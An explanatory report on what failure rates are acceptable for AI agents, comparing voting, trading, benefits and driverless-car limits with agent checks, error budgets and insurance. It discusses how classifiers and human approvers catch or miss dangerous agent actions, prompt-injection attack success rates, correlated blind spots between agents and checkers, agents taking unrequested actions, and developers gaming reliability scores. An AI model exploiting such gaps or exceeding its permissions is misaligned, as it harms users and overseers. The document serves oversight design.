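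In 2002, Congress required voting systems used in federal elections to meet the error rate limit in the FEC standards in effect that October (U.S. Code, *Voting systems standards*, 2014). Newer guidelines from the Election Assistance Commission (EAC), *Requirements for VVSG 2.0* (2021), use a simpler test. A system must read at least 10 million ballot positions without an error, and if the laboratory tests more, those must be error-free too. In a test of 10 million positions, a machine with a true error rate of 1 in 10 million would pass only 37% of the time, and one with a rate of 1 in 195 million would pass 95% of the time.

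According to *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) Frequently Asked Questions*, from the voting-machine maker ES&S, version 2.0 of the guidelines was still the latest adopted as of October 2026. States don't have to follow the guidelines, but most use at least some of them.

The EAC allows a much higher failure rate for paper handling. A machine may jam, feed several ballots at once or reject a good ballot at a combined rate of up to 1 in 500. When a scanner jams, a poll worker sees it and can feed the ballot again, but a misread mark can change the result without anyone noticing. The retailer could likewise accept many more handovers to staff than wrong refunds, because a wrong refund may stay in the accounts unnoticed.

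The legal error rate counts only mistakes made by the voting system, not by voters. An operator would find it harder to separate an agent's mistakes from the customer's, because part of an agent's job is to work out what an unclear request means. If the retailer blamed the customer for every misunderstanding, it would report a misleadingly low failure rate. The law also requires that voters be able to check and correct their choices before casting a ballot, and systems must generally warn anyone who has picked too many candidates. An agent that shows the customer what it is about to do would offer some of the same protection.

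At a failure rate of 1 in 500,000, the retailer's 20,000 consequential actions a day would include one failure every 25 days. Passing the equivalent test would take about 77 days of traffic without an error. The tester would also need to know the right answer each time, which is easy when a laboratory has marked the ballots itself but much harder with real customers. The law also requires every voting system to produce a permanent paper record that officials can audit and recount by hand.

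### Automated trading

Under the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, US brokers whose software sends orders directly to stock exchanges must have controls against erroneous and duplicate orders. According to Mondaq, they also need controls on orders that would exceed preset credit and capital thresholds. The rule does not set an acceptable number of erroneous orders.

A failure at Knight Capital, a large US brokerage, shows why such limits matter. On August 1, 2012, some orders triggered a known coding defect that stopped the firm's automated router from recognising when an order had been filled (UNSW, *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*), so it kept sending more. The router sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2013).

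Knight's risk-monitoring tool was not connected to its order-entry system, according to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Orders kept going out after the firm had passed its own capital thresholds, while its technology staff looked for the fault. Knight lost $460 million, or about $10 million for every minute the router ran. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that staff received 97 automatic emails about an error before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

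Knight Capital paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under Rule 15c3-5. The SEC also faulted Knight for not properly reviewing whether its controls worked. The law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* concludes that a firm should have controls that halt a system when the system itself behaves abnormally.

An average failure rate would have been little help here, because Knight could have measured the router's errors on July 31 and found almost none. A limit on exposure works even if the estimated failure rate is badly wrong, which makes it especially suitable for AI agents. The retailer's agent moves $800,000 a day, or about $33,000 an hour. If the payment software blocked payments beyond $50,000 in any hour, someone would have an hour to react before a runaway agent could lose more than that. The limit has to be in the software that makes the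 payments, because only showing the total on a dashboard would repeat Knight's mistake.

A cap like this doesn't stop small errors. The retailer's 40 improper refunds come to $1,200 a day and would never trigger it, so the retailer still needs a target for ordinary mistakes. It would also need caps for other kinds of harm, such as a limit on how many customer records the agent can open in an hour.

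### Government benefit decisions

Michigan and Australia both automated decisions about people on benefits without enforcing a limit on wrongful accusations. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system called MiDAS decide by itself whether claimants had committed fraud. If a claimant's records didn't match an employer's, the system sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the claimant no longer checked. It treated a missing reply as evidence of fraud. The penalty could be four times the benefits in question, plus interest.

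Michigan's unemployment agency later reviewed fraud findings from its MiDAS system. Of the 40,195 findings made by the computer alone, 85% were wrong. Of another 22,589 that involved a person in some way, 44% were wrong (Charette, 2018, *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, IEEE Spectrum).

Many alarms about rare events are false, but Michigan penalized people based on its alarms without checking them first. The retailer would do the same if it automatically closed the account of every customer whose refund looked suspicious.

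Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income from the tax office. Where it lacked better information, it spread the annual figure evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging makes it look as if the person earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hid it while on benefits. The person then had to find old payslips to prove otherwise.

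In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them. The software behind these claims averaged incomes as its designers intended, so a test against the specification could have found no errors. An operator who measures only whether an agent follows the company's policy will likewise miss unlawful actions if the policy itself is unlawful.

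The United States has a ceiling for errors in benefits. Under the Payment Integrity Information Act of 2019, a federal agency must report an improper payment rate below 10% for each programme that requires an estimate. The rate is a share of the money paid rather than the decisions made, and it includes underpayments as well as overpayments. If a programme exceeds the ceiling, the agency has to give Congress a plan for improvement, but the payments continue.

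Ten percent is very high compared with the other limits in this section, and with the 0.15% of the retailer's money that its agent pays improperly. One reason is that many improper payments result from missing documents or claimants' mistakes. The ceiling also doesn't directly protect people from being falsely accused, as those in Michigan were, because a false accusation is not a payment. An agency under pressure to reduce overpayments might even make more false accusations. An operator that uses agents to detect fraud should therefore set a separate limit on the share of its accusations that are false, and have someone check a sample of all its accusations, including cases where the accused person never replied.

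### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are usually judged against human drivers. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

Despite that record, California barred Waymo from freeways on November 11, 2026, after several of its cars entered a construction closure. One had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Carscoops's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reported that one of the two recalls had no fix yet.

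California's decision can be reasonable even if Waymo's cars are much safer on average. An average over all roads may hide a weakness on freeways that all its cars share, and driving around a police roadblock could have ended badly. The injury record is also weaker evidence about deaths, because Americans have only a little over one road death per 100 million miles, and human drivers would have had about three in the distance that Waymo analysed.

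The restriction was also narrow. A week later, Waymo's cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. The retailer could respond to a serious mistake in the same way. If its agent made fewer errors than staff overall but started exporting customer records without permission, the retailer could remove its ability to export records and let it keep answering questions about deliveries.

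### The limits side by side

Some people affected by an error can challenge it much more easily than others. A candidate can ask for a recount because the paper ballots still exist. In Michigan, claimants had a right of appeal, but it helped little if they never saw the notice. The retailer can easily correct a wrongly refused refund if the customer can reach a person, but it can't easily correct a data leak.

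| System | Unit | Rate or limit | Possible harm | Can it be undone? | Who can contest it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft systems | Flight hour, for each failure condition | About 1 in 1 billion if catastrophic | Many deaths | No | Victims' families, afterwards |
| Industrial safeguards | Demand or hour | At SIL 4, below 1 in 10,000 demands or 1 in 100 million hours | Deaths | No | Workers and neighbours, afterwards |
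| Voting machines | Ballot position | At most 1 in 500,000 under the 2001 draft; no errors in a test of 10 million under VVSG 2.0 | Wrong election result | Yes, if a recount finds the error in time | Usually candidates, through a recount |
| Automated trading | Money at risk | Credit and capital thresholds set by the firm | Large losses and disrupted markets | Rarely | The firm, by asking an exchange to cancel clearly erroneous trades |
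| US benefit payments | Dollars paid | Below 10% improper | Wasted money, or people paid too little | Often | The recipient, by appeal |
| Automated fraud and debt findings | None enforced | None enforced | Wrongful debts and penalties | Partly, through refunds | The accused person, if the notice arrives |
| Driverless cars | Miles | No fixed rate; Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers | Injuries and deaths | No | Injured people, afterwards; regulators at any time |

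## What standards have been proposed for AI agents?

AI agents have no accepted limit comparable to the FAA's for aircraft or Nacha's for bank debits. Even the measures are unsettled. According to the consultancy IntuitionLabs (2026), no standards body had published an agreed definition of an agent's "uptime" or "human intervention rate" as of September 2026. Researchers at Princeton have suggested a number, Anthropic has used a comparison with human users, and EU law requires a process in which the developer chooses the number. Other schemes attach a consequence to failures, such as a halt to changes or a payout. (The retailer's figures in this section are illustrative.)

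### Three to five nines

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *New Paper* that agents working autonomously in high-stakes settings need three to five nines of accuracy (99.9% to 99.999%). They doubt that agents built on language models are on track to get there. Accuracy here means the share of tasks done correctly, so the standard covers task failures but not policy violations.

They offer the figure of three to five nines (99.9% to 99.999%) in reply to an objection, not as a minimum for deployment. The objection is that if an agent is right 99% of the time, perhaps nobody needs to care whether its errors are predictable. They argue that reliability becomes a "non-issue" only at three to five nines. Below that, an operator still has to know which tasks the agent fails at, and how badly. By this reasoning, an agent with 99% accuracy could be acceptable if it recognised the other 1% of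 tasks and handed them over.

They do not derive the range from the cost of a failure, and it doesn't suit every kind of failure. The retailer's cost-based targets ran from 2% of interactions for minor errors to 1 in 500,000 for data leaks. Three nines would be 20 times stricter than necessary for minor errors, while five nines would allow five times too many leaks. The range also needs to specify a task length because, as Mittal points out, a model that is less than perfect at each step will miss any fixed target once the task is long enough.

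They are pessimistic partly because accuracy rose much faster than reliability in their tests. Their overall reliability score did rise, and it would reach 100% in three years if the trend continued in a straight line. They reject that forecast because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before. Getting from 99% to 99.9% would then take about as much work as getting from 90% to 99%.

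The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made the same observation in 2025 and called it the "march of nines". *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) uses it to argue that people will have to keep checking agents' work, because each extra nine of reliability is hard to achieve. But each extra nine also allows runs ten times as long, which cuts the number of checks to a tenth.

Equal effort for each nine is therefore less gloomy than it sounds, since it means that the failure rate falls tenfold for every fixed amount of work. What matters is how long each nine takes. The τ-bench results for an early and a recent model allow a rough estimate:

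| | Claude 3 Haiku (early 2024) | GPT-5.5 (2026) | Further cut needed for three nines | Further cut needed for five nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that failed the task | 79.5% | 20.5% | 205-fold | 20,500-fold |
| Runs with a violation | 64.1% | 6.4% | 64-fold | 6,400-fold |

Violations fell tenfold in about two years. At that pace, agents would reach three nines on violations in just under four more years and five nines in just under eight. Task failures fell only about fourfold, so three nines would take eight years and five nines about 15. Claude 3 Haiku was a small, cheap model even in 2024, so the comparison probably exaggerates the pace. Such forecasts are also fragile. A 2026 preprint by Mahendrakar, which Zhao cites, argues that every forecast of high reliability depends on which model of agent failure is right.

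The pace may also have changed. The Princeton group's dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, stops at GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so it doesn't show how the models of late 2026 perform. Some newer models have already reached three nines (99.9% reliability) for one narrow kind of failure. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes tests of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against the company's latest models, even with no extra safeguards. Anthropic commissioned the tests, and the testers had tuned the attacks against an older model, so a determined attacker might succeed more often.

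*New Paper* also understated outcome consistency, reporting scores from 30% to 75%. The group later found that its formula had given zero to every task with mixed results. With the corrected formula and a slightly different set of models, the tracker's scores range from 55% to 87%. The group still finds that reliability is improving more slowly than accuracy, and that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than their predecessors on the general research tasks in GAIA.

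Results on long professional tasks are much less encouraging. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* tests agents on 122 such tasks from 55 sub-industries. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest pass rate, at 45.9%, followed by Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 at 43.4%, and GPT-6 Astra at 42.6%. The tasks are meant to be hard, so these results don't show how often the same models would get a simple refund wrong. But they rule out any general claim that the newest agents have reached 99.9% reliability. For now, that level is realistic for narrow types of failure that are well defended against, but agents are far from it on long, varied jobs.

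In their full paper, Rabanser and colleagues recommend that each organisation set its own minimum scores for consistency and safety, instead of proposing a number themselves. An agent would have to meet these minimums before moving from a sandboxed pilot to live work. They warn that developers could game the scores, and that companies might use a good score to justify deploying an agent too early.

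### As safe as the average user

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asked users to approve actions one at a time. From August 14, 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans ran in "auto mode" unless the user had chosen another setting. In this mode, a classifier examines each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Claude then looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

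Anthropic tested whether auto mode was "as safe or safer than an average user clicking through prompts". Auto mode met this standard, blocking 89% of dangerous commands while human testers caught 13.6%. In October the company announced that it would make auto mode the default in most Claude apps on the same plans.

The weakness of this standard is that a poor human baseline permits almost anything. Suppose the retailer's agent proposes 40 improper refunds a day, and the staff who approve refunds are as inattentive as those testers:

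| Who checks the refunds | Improper refunds caught | Improper refunds paid each day |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 13.6% | 35 |
| An automatic check that barely beats them | 14% | 34 |
| An automatic check as good as auto mode | 89% | 4 |

Both automatic checks meet the standard, though one is nearly useless. The comparison is also made per action, so it doesn't limit the total number of failures. Anthropic reports that its business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. If the check that barely passes let the retailer's agent do 25% more work, the retailer would pay 43 improper refunds a day, more than it paid with inattentive staff.

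A developer's design choices can also lower the baseline. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. People reject plans for many reasons besides danger, but the gap suggests that they pay more attention to a few large decisions than to hundreds of small ones. Well-designed human review would therefore be a tougher standard of comparison than people who click through prompts by habit.

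The average also doesn't show differences between users. Someone who reads every command and would catch 95% of the dangerous ones is worse off with a classifier that catches 89%. That person can switch back to manual approval, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Anthropic also designed the classifier never to approve some actions, such as sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination.

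The relative test is sound for choosing between two available options. Keeping the prompts would have left most users with the worse option. But the test can't establish that the better option is good enough, so an operator who uses the test should add a fixed limit on the failures that get past the check.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Its Articles 9 and 15 apply only to *high-risk* systems. These are either systems used in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, or systems put to uses listed in an annex, including hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. An agent that handles a shop's refunds probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but one that decides which customers can buy on credit might.

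Article 9 requires the system's provider, usually its developer, to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must design the system to remove or reduce these risks as far as is technically feasible, and add controls for those it can't eliminate. It must then judge that the remaining (*residual*) risk is acceptable for each hazard and overall. It must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance.

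Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must declare the accuracy level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use.

Neither article sets a numerical limit. The requirement to judge residual risk resembles the British ALARP test, but lacks the numerical boundaries that HSE publishes for the risk of death. The duty to declare accuracy is more useful to a buyer, who can compare the declared figure with the system's accuracy in practice. But the figure depends heavily on the provider's choice of denominator, so a buyer should ask which one the provider used.

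These duties do not apply yet. The Act's general starting date was August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Those rules will apply to the listed uses from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval of the changes in June.

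The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Under the Act, a system is presumed to comply if it conforms to a *harmonised standard*, a specification that the EU has formally recognised. In May 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standards for high-risk systems. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026 and covers quality management, or how a company organises its work. The others were still in development, so providers had no official method for setting the thresholds that Article 9 requires.

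Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only bought itself time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. A provider could also object that its requirements are too imprecise, because two companies could judge very different failure rates acceptable and each believe that it had complied.

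General standards outside the EU also set no maximum failure rate. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages its use of AI but does not limit how often a system may fail.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a more detailed process. A company would first define what counts as a failure and the conditions in which the system should work, then choose metrics, test the system, monitor it and plan how to respond to failures. For agents, the company would also assess their permissions, actions and the information they keep between tasks. The aim is to keep failures detectable, limited in severity and recoverable. The process would not set a target failure rate, but it would establish which failures and conditions a target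 covered.

### Release decisions and error budgets

Many companies that use agents still rely on human approval before a change goes live. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes two VentureBeat surveys about letting agents deploy code or system changes after automated checks alone. In July 2026, 75% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said they already allowed this for some changes or planned to within a year. That share fell to 56% in August, while the share who expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

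The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom about 118 worked at organisations with autonomous agents. Even if those 118 were a random sample, the 56% would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Neither survey used a random sample, and each questioned a separate group of VentureBeat readers and panel members who had chosen to take part. A 19-point drop in one month seems too fast to be only a change of policy. The drop also appeared among people with the final say over AI purchases, from 88% to 61%, so the different mix of job roles doesn't explain it.

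In the August survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test AI systems before deployment said that an agent or other AI feature had passed its tests and then caused a failure that affected customers within the past year. A standard that applies only before release would have missed all of these failures.

An *error budget* applies after release. The idea comes from software operations, where a team might promise that a service will handle 99.9% of requests correctly. The remaining 0.1% is the budget. If the team uses it up before the end of the month, it stops releasing changes, apart from repairs, until the service is back within its limit. The number of failures allowed is

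error budget = target failure rate × number of interactions in the period

The retailer could give each severity class its own budget and decide in advance what happens when the budget runs out:

| Failure | Target | Allowed in 30 days | Response when the budget runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor error | 2% | 6,000 | Stop changing the agent, except to fix errors |
| Wrong refund | 0.2% | 600 | Have staff approve every refund |
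| Data leak | 1 in 500,000 | 0.6 | Remove the agent's access to customer records |

At 40 wrong refunds a day, the retailer would use up its refund budget on day 15, and a single leak would use up its leak budget.

The responses in the last two rows go further than the usual freeze on changes, which works well for ordinary software because new releases cause many of its failures. But an agent can keep making the same 40 wrong refunds a day when nobody changes anything, and fraudsters can raise its failure rate without touching its code. An operator therefore needs to reduce what the agent may do on its own as well as how often developers may update it.

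Software teams also treat an unused error budget as a reason to release changes faster. That is reasonable when the errors are slow web pages, and perhaps when they are wrong addresses, but a month without leaks is not a reason for the retailer to take more risks with customer records.

### Insurance

Insurance could put a price on an agent's failure rate. If a supplier paid the retailer $100 for each wrong refund, a failure rate of 0.4% would cost the supplier an average of $0.40 per interaction. Halving the rate would save it $0.20, so it would have a reason to improve even if nobody set a target. Ordinary contracts give suppliers much less reason to improve. Hua and colleagues note that the 2025 business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic cap the companies' liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions.

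Hua and colleagues designed a scheme that pays customers automatically when an agent breaks a rule:

1. The agent's provider promises that the agent will follow a rule that software can check, such as emailing only the people on a list. It puts money into a locked account and fixes the payout for each violation.
2. Software records the agent's tool calls and creates digital fingerprints of the record, which would reveal any later tampering.
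3. A user who notices a violation files a claim and puts down a deposit.
4. An independent verifier compares the record with the rule. If the agent broke the rule, the user receives the payout and gets the deposit back. Otherwise the provider keeps the deposit.

If the provider does not produce an intact record within three days, the user wins. The company facing a complaint about an agent often holds all the evidence, and this rule addresses that problem.

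The scheme depends on how reliably its checks detect violations. Across three benchmarks, the software detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. For customer-service agents, it did so in only 16% to 19%, mainly because the agents obtained permission in ordinary conversation and left no structured record of it. At 19%, the supplier in the example would pay less than $0.08 per interaction instead of $0.40, so it would have much less reason to improve. When Hua and colleagues changed the agents' software to record permissions and similar facts explicitly, detection rose to between 58% and 63% for customer service and to 79.8% overall.

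False alarms are a more serious problem at low failure rates. With the improved records, the software wrongly reported violations in 22 of 298 clean runs (7.4%). A dishonest customer who filed a claim after every clean interaction would win about one claim in 14. With a payout of $100, this would be profitable unless the deposit was at least $8, which would discourage honest customers with small claims. A dishonest provider could also trigger violations in its own sessions to get its money out before real users could claim it.

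Hua and colleagues' scheme pays out for violations, but they did not model how large the payouts and reserves should be, so it does not yet set a market price for violations.

Commercial insurers have also started to cover agents. Cyber insurers spent years defining what counts as a hack and now face new questions about losses that agents cause (Rooprai and Saini, *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, 2026). In November 2026, the insurer Cowbell announced a separate liability policy for small and medium-sized US businesses whose agents act on their behalf (Insurance Journal, *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs*, 2026). The policy covers situations outside standard cyber and general liability policies, which increasingly exclude AI (Rosanes, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, 2026).

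A premium works as a standard only if it depends on how often the agent fails. An insurer that charges all retailers of the same size the same premium gives them no reason to reduce wrong refunds. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that raised $10 million in October, wants to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions before they happen and cover the remaining risk with its own money. Harbor could avoid the problem of flat premiums because it would have both the data to measure a client's failure rate and a financial reason to lower it.

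## How far can approvals and automatic checks lower the failure rate?

A target applies to the whole system, so an agent that attempts too many violations can still meet it if a check stops enough of them. The check may be a person who approves each action or software that blocks some of them. If the agent attempts violations at rate *p*, and the check catches a share *d* of them, the rate that remains is the *residual rate*:

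residual rate = *p* × (1 − *d*)

A check has to catch 90% of violations to lower the rate from 1 in 1,000 actions to 1 in 10,000, and 99% to lower it to 1 in 100,000.

The retailer's agent pays wrong refunds in 0.4% of interactions, and the target is 0.2%, so a check that caught half of them would be enough. (All the retailer's figures in this section are illustrative.) If the agent also attempted to leak data in 1 in 10,000 interactions, a check would have to catch 98% of those attempts to meet the retailer's target of 1 in 500,000.

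The formula counts all violations, including those the check never examines. If a fifth of violations occur in unreviewed actions, a check that catches 90% of the rest catches only 72% of all violations.

### When the agent and the check miss the same cases

The chance that two checks both miss a violation, as Wang and colleagues point out, is

Pr(first misses) × Pr(second misses, given that the first missed)

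The value of a second check therefore depends on how well it does on the cases that got past the first. Suppose the agent attempts 1,000 violations in a million actions, and the first check catches 900:

| Share of the first check's misses that the second catches | Violations left per million actions |
|---|---|
| No second check | 100 |
| 5% | 95 |
| 50% | 50 |
| 90% (independent misses) | 10 |

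The same problem arises between an agent and a single check. Suppose that in every 10,000 interactions the agent attempts 5 obviously wrong refunds and 5 subtly wrong ones, and that a check catches 99% of the obvious ones and 60% of the subtle ones. About 2 get through. If a better model stops making the obvious mistakes, the agent's own failure rate halves, but about 2 wrong refunds still get through because the check was already catching almost all of the obvious ones. The retailer would need to measure *d* again every time it changed the model.

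Language models tend to make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard of four-option questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. This agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even if different companies had made them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' errors became more similar as their capabilities grew.

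These were exam questions, so the percentages don't carry over to refunds. But they are a reason to doubt that a checker is independent just because it comes from another company. According to Wang and colleagues, a checking model helps most when it reads evidence that the agent did not use. The retailer's check could look up the purchase date in the order database instead of relying on the agent's summary.

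### People and software as approvers

The finding that auto mode caught 89% of dangerous commands and human testers 13.6% comes from a controlled study that Anthropic published in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Approving it never ran anything dangerous.)

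The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, and auto mode blocked 937 of them. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

Blocking every command that either auto mode or the testers rejected would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused just 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. They would have refused about 16 if they had been as good at spotting these as the rest.

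Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those under auto mode.

Both results warrant caution because Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. The testers also had less reason to be careful than a developer at work, since they were not protecting their own code. But habitual approval is not limited to the experiment. Real users approve 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts turned off. Most of those prompts were presumably harmless, so the 97% figure doesn't measure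 how many dangerous actions users let through.

The comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so the ranking could reverse if the pipeline flagged the two modes at different rates. For example, if it had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would have appeared in at least 0.063% of all manual sessions and at least 0.072% of all auto mode sessions.

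People did much better in a study of everyday tasks, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

| How participants controlled the agent | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person |
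|---|---|---|
| Approved or refused every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| Decided only on actions that a model had referred to them | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| Set standing rules in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 |

The participants judged 18 prompts in plain language, which is easier than judging hundreds of shell commands. Seven of the 18 actions were unrequested, so they also had far more practice at refusing than most users get. The middle row also illustrates that when a person can overrule an automatic check, the system stops only the actions that the person refuses. The model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who then approved them 46% of the time.

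The standing rules did little because participants mostly used them to postpone the decision. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and they explicitly approved 90% of the unrequested actions that went ahead under this system.

User approval is even less reliable when prompts give little information about an action's consequences. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions automatically, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but didn't make clear how it would affect the files.

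### How good are automatic checks?

The published catch rates for automatic checks are fairly similar. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives results for the earlier version, from March 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of OpenAI's comparable system, Auto-review, on artificial cases.

| Check | Test cases | Missed | Failures cut by a factor of |
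|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, March | 52 real actions that exceeded the user's instructions | 17% | 6 |
| Auto mode, March | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | 5.7% | 18 |
| Auto mode, August | 1,053 planted commands | 11% | 9 |
| Auto-review, April | Artificial actions that exceeded the user's instructions | 9.7% | 10 |

A check of this kind therefore cuts the failure rate about tenfold. That would be enough for the retailer's wrong refunds but not for its data leaks, which need a 50-fold cut.

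The 17% is the most realistic figure but also the least certain, because it is based on only about 9 misses in 52 actions. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or someone later flagged, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. Trębacz and colleagues themselves warn against treating Auto-review as a guarantee of security.

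### The cost of blocking good actions

A check on an agent can catch more violations by blocking more actions overall, including legitimate ones. The March version of auto mode had two stages, which were a quick filter that erred towards blocking and then a slower review of the calls it flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the quick filter alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%. The second stage cut this to 0.4% but raised the share of real excessive actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

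At those rates, the retailer's 20,000 consequential actions a day, including 40 wrong refunds, would turn out like this:

| Check | Wrong refunds paid | Good actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0 |
| Both stages | 7 | 80 |
| Quick filter alone | 3 | 1,700 |

If each blocked action costs $5 in staff time, using the quick filter alone would stop about four more wrong refunds a day than using both stages, but would cost about $8,100 more. That would be worth it only if each failure cost more than about $1,900. For a $100 refund, the retailer should use both stages. Even with both, about 70% of blocked actions would be good ones, because violations are rare.

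False blocks also add up over long runs. At 0.4% per action, an agent that submits 100 good actions for review has a 33% chance that at least one is blocked. According to Anthropic, the session continues after a false block in auto mode, so the agent usually needs only one extra attempt. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, in which 720 of 10,000 actions needed review and Auto-review refused 7. The agent found another way in 4 of those cases and asked the user in the other 3, so the user got 3 interruptions instead of 720.

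Better evidence can reduce false blocks without letting more violations through. Wang and colleagues cite a study of payment approval in which a rule that counted independent sources of evidence blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best vote-counting rule at the same level of safety.

Software can also lower *p* by giving the agent a specific reminder at the right moment. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *FIRE*, wrote rules that detect situations in which a coding agent had previously failed. For instance, when an agent tries to finish after starting a server, one rule reminds it to make sure the server will keep running. In a randomised test on the 14 tasks that the rules covered, agents succeeded in 61% of runs with the rules and 39% without them. Generic messages to review, verify or reconsider the work had little effect, with success rates of 36% to 43%.

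Agarwal and Jain work for a vendor, Failproof AI, and each of those percentages comes from only 28 runs. They also developed the rules from failures on the same benchmark, so the gain on unfamiliar tasks could be smaller.

### Making each failure cost less

An operator can also reduce the loss from failures rather than their frequency. Suppose 39 of the retailer's 40 wrong refunds cost $30 each and the other costs $8,000, for a total of $9,170. If the payment software sent every refund above $200 to a person, who stopped the $8,000 one, the number of wrong refunds would fall only from 40 to 39, but the loss would fall by 87%. Like trading limits, the $200 limit also works against failures that nobody predicted, as long as the agent can't change it.

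Delaying an action can also lower the failure rate, but only if a person or a program checks the action before it goes ahead. The retailer could hold refunds until the evening, then compare them with its order records before any money leaves. Customers would have to wait, but if the comparison caught half the wrong refunds, the retailer would meet its 0.2% target. Wang and colleagues note that an effect held back in this way doesn't need to be undone.

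Undoing a mistake afterwards is less dependable than it sounds. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, suggests that agents provide checkpoints and rollback, so that developers don't have to catch every problem before approving it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration:

- Someone has recorded the earlier state in full.
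- The person or agent doing the restoring can write it back without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside has seen the change or acted on it.

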